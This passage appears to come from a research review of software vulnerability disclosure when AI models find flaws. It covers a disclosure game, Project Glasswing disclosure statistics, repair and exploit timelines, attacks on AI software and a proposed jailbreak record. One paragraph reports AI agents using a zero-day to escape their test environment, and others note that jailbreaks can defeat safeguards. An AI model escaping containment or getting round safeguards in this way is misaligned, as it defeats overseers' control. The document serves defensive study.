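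The full game gives similar results. Moving both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's losses. Landolt and colleagues measure these losses in units of the damage that one exploit does in a week when nobody has the patch, and add a small amount for the defender's work. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the losses fall from 13.2 to 9.5.

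The lab also loses something for every week it delays the public release. Taking this into account, Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when there are two flaws and 12 weeks when there is one. They repeated the calculation for four successive model releases, with 150 random variations of the success rates for each. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the variations, depending on the release.

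Landolt and colleagues got those success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, each of whom turned benchmark results into weekly rates. The rates aren't based on observing people find or patch flaws. The random variations reflect how much the five roles disagreed. But the roles probably share many of the model's errors, so their disagreement may understate the real uncertainty.

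The length of the head start also depends on how much the lab loses by waiting, which outsiders can't observe. Landolt and colleagues set this loss at 0.05 units a week, a value they chose from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the whole game. A lab that would lose more by waiting would choose a shorter head start. They say the game identifies a strategy but not a precise duration.

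Several other assumptions simplify the contest. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes the defender stronger than in reality. The attacker cares only about doing damage. There is only one defender, so early access helps everyone who uses the software. In practice, a lab chooses its partners, and a small company or volunteer project left out could face the same attackers later without the head start.

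The game also assumes that attackers can't get a model of similar ability during the head start. But a rival lab could release one, or an attacker could steal a partner's account. The same problem arises after the public release if the lab relies on safeguards to keep the model's most dangerous skills from attackers, because a jailbreak would give them those skills.

Even so, the game suggests that writing and testing patches faster would help most. The rates at which defenders did this work affected the success of attacks more than any of the attacker's rates did. Faster installation also helped. When users installed patches at a rate of about 45% a week or more, the attacker gained nothing by studying the patches.

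## What the records show about disclosure and exploitation

Disclosure theory predicts that publishing a flaw brings more attackers and a faster fix. Records of real attacks can test parts of this prediction, but nearly all of them concern conventional software, and they date an attack by when somebody noticed it.

### Attacks before and after publication

Bilge and Dumitraș's *Before We Knew It* (2012) looked for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet published. It used records from 11 million computers showing when each program file first appeared. The study searched these records for files that security companies had since linked to known flaws, and checked which files had appeared before the flaw was published. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, known as zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as such.

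These attacks lasted 312 days on average, the figure Axelrod and Iliev used to estimate stealth. After publication, the volume of attacks on the same flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The volume started very low because attackers tend to use a secret flaw on only a few chosen targets. The rise doesn't show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret. Some became public because someone caught an attack, which might have spread anyway. The method misses flaws that nobody published and attacks that left no file behind.

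To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers have to compare flaws published in different ways. Ransbotham and Mitra (2011) did this in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, using security alerts from 960 customers of an American security company. When a flaw had been public from the start, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more customers, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Their 2015 study also found that full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them to more targets, but it found no change in total volume. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, and they suggested that attackers may focus on periods when defenders are busy.

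The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because fewer users have installed the fix by then. But finders choose which flaws to publish at once and which to report privately, and the two groups may differ. Alerts also depend on software recognising an attack, and security companies often can't write the detection rule until the flaw is public. Attacks on secret flaws are therefore undercounted, which exaggerates the effect of publication.

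### More disclosures after Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing let researchers see what happens when some companies suddenly find many more flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, examined 13 organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve were partners at the launch on 7 April 2026, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic, and IBM joined in May. Mosk used the CVE List, the international register that gives each published software flaw a number, and added entries from China's national database.

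Mosk compared how fast disclosures grew in these firms and in 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. The comparison assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the project, even if they started at different levels. Over the six months after the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. That is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose about two and a half times. Adding nine Russian firms made no difference, since they had published only ten flaws in total that year.

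Most of these flaws were probably new discoveries. A firm reserves a CVE number before it publishes a flaw, and the median wait between the two fell from 75 days to 22. If the firms had been clearing a backlog, the wait should have grown. The average firm's own staff also went from about 4 credited discoveries a month to 32. (A firm that reserves the number only when its fix is ready will have a short wait even for an old discovery.)

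Mythos Preview's share of the rise is less certain. The Chinese firms couldn't use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was released publicly in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate change in that month, the rise linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. Measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the rise was about 40%. That comparison covers only April and May, because Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organisations in June without naming them.

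The average number of flaws published each month shows how much individual firms differed.

| Firm | Group | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Other large firm | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Tenda | Chinese | 42 | 49 | 30 |
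| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Oracle wasn't a launch partner, but its disclosures grew more than Microsoft's or Google's. It may have gained access in June or done well with other tools.

The Chinese firms also work under different rules. Since 2021, they have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the law restricts what anyone may share abroad. If the authorities had started to hold back more flaws in April, the Glasswing firms would have appeared to pull ahead. Mosk found no sign of this, and Chinese vendors published more flaws in their own products after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46. However, public data can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every database.

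The project also changed where outsiders looked for flaws. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. This fits with people and AI models competing to find some of the same flaws, but part of the drop may continue a decline that began in 2025.

### A smaller share of a larger number

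All these disclosures could also have helped attackers. Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one kept by CISA and a larger one kept by the security company VulnCheck. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited, relative to each comparison group.

| When attackers exploited the flaw | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large firms |
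|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | −0.9 (from 1.4%) | −0.6 (from 1.6%), could be chance |
| Within three months | −0.8 (from 1.7%), could be chance | −1.2 (from 1.9%) |
| By the day of publication | −0.8 (from 1.2%) | −0.9 (from 1.4%) |

The share fell in both comparisons, but the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

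Suppose that a group of firms publishes 500 flaws a month and attackers exploit 7 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then get a better model and publish 1,500 a month, and attackers still exploit 7. The share has fallen to 0.5%, but users face as many exploited flaws as before.

The share and the number would be the same in each of four cases. If attackers would never have found the other 1,000 flaws, publishing them lowered the share without protecting anyone. If attackers would have found some of them next year, the firms have prevented future attacks, but the benefit won't appear in the data until then. Attackers may also have time for only about seven flaws a month, and now just have more to choose from. Or the number might have risen to twelve without the project because attackers have better tools too, in which case keeping it at seven is a success.

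Mosk attributes the lower zero-day share to the addition of flaws that attackers weren't using, though he calls the fall suggestive rather than established. When a firm searches its code, it usually finds flaws that nobody has caught attackers using, whereas many zero-days become public because someone detects an attack. Adding thousands of flaws of the first kind lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

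A fall in the number of zero-days would be better evidence that the firms are getting ahead of attackers. But the Glasswing firms together have only about four a month, or 24 in six months. If the true rate fell by a quarter, the expected total would be 18, but a total of 18 or fewer would occur about one time in eight even if the rate had not changed. Before the launch, attackers had also probably developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months.

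The count of exploited flaws is also imprecise, and it comes only from the comparison with the 26 large firms, which ends in May. Mosk's standard error is compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about 38% in flaws exploited within three months, and with a doubling in flaws exploited within one month.

The Chinese firms are a poor comparison for early attacks. Evidence that a flaw in a Chinese product has been exploited emerges a median of 175 days after the flaw is published, often because a botnet has taken over routers or cameras. For Glasswing products, the median is the day of publication. The three-month comparison includes only 8 flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months of publication, compared with 59 in Glasswing products. With so few Chinese cases, the result depends mostly on the change within the Glasswing firms.

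Two other measures suggest that the additional flaws weren't harmless. A standard scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, though early scores depend heavily on a flaw's general features. The number of Glasswing flaws with published attack code also rose by about two-thirds relative to the 26 large firms, but there was no matching rise in recorded attacks.

### Fixes that nobody has installed

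Mosk found that the security teams behind several versions of Linux still prepared fixes for Glasswing flaws in a median of one day. He couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes, and an administrator might leave one uninstalled for months.

Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which fixes reached half of the computers in 27 days when software updated itself silently and in 41 days when users had to act. In large organisations, a fix for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

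The extra disclosures could therefore leave slow installers worse off while protecting quick ones, as in the model by Choi and his co-authors. The CVE List can't separate the two groups, because it has one entry per flaw however many users have installed the fix.

### How long repairs take

Lbath and colleagues studied repair times in a sample of 1,417 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors. Despite the surge in discoveries in 2026, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter had the highest median, 148 days, but its data covered only six weeks and 28 fixes. In 2026, Google fixed Chrome flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, down from 50 days in 2020 to 2023. It took only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

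Mosk likewise found that Glasswing vendors were no slower than other vendors to fix flaws reported by the same programme. His estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

These figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed. If a project receives 100 reports, fixes 25 in a month each and ignores the rest, its median repair time is one month. Lbath and colleagues therefore also counted how many reports had led to a fix.

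| Who reported the flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, an AI system whose reports people select | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| XBOW, an AI system, through a bounty platform | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Some of the reports in the lower rows were still recent, so more fixes may follow. The flaws also differ in severity, and some reports may be wrong. But if a project's volunteers can fix ten flaws a month, sending them a thousand reports won't get a thousand fixed. Low fix rates also predate AI. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux developers fixed within 90 days only 26% of the bugs reported by syzbot, an automatic testing system.

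The Glasswing firms may also have a backlog. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 organisations. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Repair may therefore already be slower for these flaws, but the public records can't show this until the firms publish them.

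### Hours to build an exploit and days to a recorded attack

Landolt and colleagues claim that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours. This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Lbath and colleagues that the time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably, because developing an exploit and carrying out an attack are different events.

| Event | Evidence | Recent timing |
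|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a working exploit | Demonstrations by AI companies and researchers | Hours, for some flaws |
| Someone publishes attack code | Public collections of exploits | Median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026 |
| Someone reports a first attack | CISA's catalogue | Median of 2 to 5 days after the CVE record in each year since 2022 |
| Attacks become widespread | Alerts and files from many computers | No comparable recent measurement |

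Landolt and colleagues cite the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how quickly attackers exploit flaws, and a report by the security company Mandiant on attacks in 2023, but they didn't measure the time themselves. Mandiant's average for that year was five days from a patch to the first observed attack, which is not the time needed to build the exploit. Landolt and colleagues' own game assumes a much slower process, in which an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 29% chance each week of deriving an exploit from a patch and takes about three and a half weeks on average.

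Lbath and colleagues describe two demonstrations that are better evidence for the claim. Within hours, Mythos Preview turned public patches into exploits for the engines that run web pages in browsers. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with published weights, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only the information that was public when each came out. These results show that an attacker with a good model can sometimes have an exploit on the day of a patch, but not how often. Mosk cites a benchmark in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 real flaws, or 17%.

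From 2020 to 2025, the median time between a flaw's CVE record and the publication of attack code was one to two days. In 2026 it was five days. Criminals have no reason to publish their exploits, so this measure mostly reflects researchers' work, and researchers may have had trouble keeping up with twice as many flaws.

To measure attacks, Lbath and colleagues used the flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE record. Each year, between 24% and 30% of these flaws were in the catalogue by the day of the record, with no trend over time. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure was flat. Mandiant, however, reported that its average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks came a week before the patch on average.

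An average and a median can differ this much in the same data. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after their patches and one flaw 100 days before its patch. The median is 3 days and the average is about −7. A few long-running zero-day attacks could therefore make Mandiant's figure negative even if attackers respond to a typical patch as quickly as before. The two sources also count from different events, the patch and the CVE record, which can come out on different days. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that part of it.

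CISA's catalogue couldn't easily show whether the time between a patch and an attack had fallen from days to hours, because it records the date CISA listed the flaw, after gathering reliable evidence of an attack. If attackers now strike six hours after a patch instead of two days, and CISA still needs three days to confirm the attack, the recorded time falls only from five days to just over three.

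Many attacks also don't depend on a patch. Of the exploited flaws that the Glasswing firms published from January 2024 to March 2026, 57% were already under attack by the day of publication, so turning patches into exploits faster could not have brought those attacks forward. By October 2026, attackers had exploited only 2.4% of all the flaws that the firms published in that period.

The first attack can also come long before attacks become widespread. In the Exchange case, about eight weeks passed between the earliest known attacks and the start of worldwide scanning. CISA's catalogue has one entry per flaw, regardless of who exploited it or how widely, so it can't show whether the gap between first and widespread attacks is shrinking.

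AI models can cut the time needed to build some exploits to hours, but the catalogues don't yet show attackers striking sooner as a result. Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet use these models at scale or in ways the catalogues record. A company deciding how fast to install a patch should probably assume it has only hours, because the catalogues would show a change only after many others had been attacked before they could patch.

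The medians can hide individual cases like a recent one involving PHP, a programming language used by many websites. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux's maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Their rule assumes that other people are likely to find the same bug, which the older rediscovery studies would not have supported.

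### Attacks on AI software

Neither Mosk nor Lbath and colleagues report separate figures for AI products. Anthropic is in the Glasswing group, but it had only about one published flaw a month before the launch and about three a month afterwards, far too few to measure how often attackers exploit them. The only direct evidence is therefore from individual cases.

Langflow, a program for building applications with language models, had a bug that let anyone on the internet run code on a server without logging in. The CVE record appeared on 7 April 2025, when a corrected version was already available, and CISA added the bug to its catalogue of exploited bugs on 5 May. Attackers were therefore using it no later than 28 days after the record appeared, and possibly much sooner, because the catalogue doesn't give the date of the first attack. This was an ordinary software bug, and each company running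 Langflow had to install the new version itself.

The developers of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many computers, disputed that it had a flaw. Anyone who could reach certain Ray servers could run code on them, but the developers said that this was a design decision and that Ray was meant for closed networks. The CVE record was published in November 2023. The security company Oligo later reported that attacks had begun that September. In November 2025, two years after the record was published, Oligo described a new campaign that used the same weakness to take over exposed Ray servers and mine cryptocurrency.

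The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to leave their test environment, according to Lbath and colleagues. The case is good evidence that AI agents can use a new flaw before it is disclosed, but because it came from a test, it provides little evidence about how quickly criminals attack AI products.

These cases became known because the attacks succeeded and someone reported them, so they can't show what share of bugs in AI software attackers exploit, or whether attackers exploit them sooner than bugs in other software. To find out, a researcher could mark which entries in the CVE List concern AI products and repeat Mosk's comparison of exploited shares. The comparison would still cover mainly ordinary bugs, since few prompt injections and hardly any jailbreaks receive a CVE number.

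### The missing record for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks have no public equivalent of the CVE List or CISA's catalogue. Forum archives show when someone posted a jailbreak, and tests show whether it worked on a particular day. Neither shows when someone first misused it, when the provider learned of it or when a fix took effect. Without those dates, nobody can calculate an exposure window or check whether publishing jailbreaks leads to faster fixes.

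A useful record would give each jailbreak an identifier shared by all providers, and group variants that the same fix stops. It would list the dates of the first known use, the first report, publication and the fix on each affected model. Reports of a jailbreak that a provider already knew about would count as rediscoveries. To compare immediate with coordinated disclosure, researchers would also need to know whether the finder of each jailbreak published it immediately.

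Providers of hosted models could record attacks more accurately than CISA, which has to wait for a victim or a security company to notice a break-in. A provider could estimate attacker-days by searching its logs for a known jailbreak and adding up the number of accounts that used it each day. No such estimate exists now, though this one would miss variants of the jailbreak that the search didn't match.

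No provider appears to publish such figures. They would reveal how long the provider's safeguards had failed, and detailed logs could expose users' private conversations. A provider could avoid most of the privacy problem by publishing only dates and daily totals, some months after the fix. Even then, the record would not cover models that people run on their own computers.
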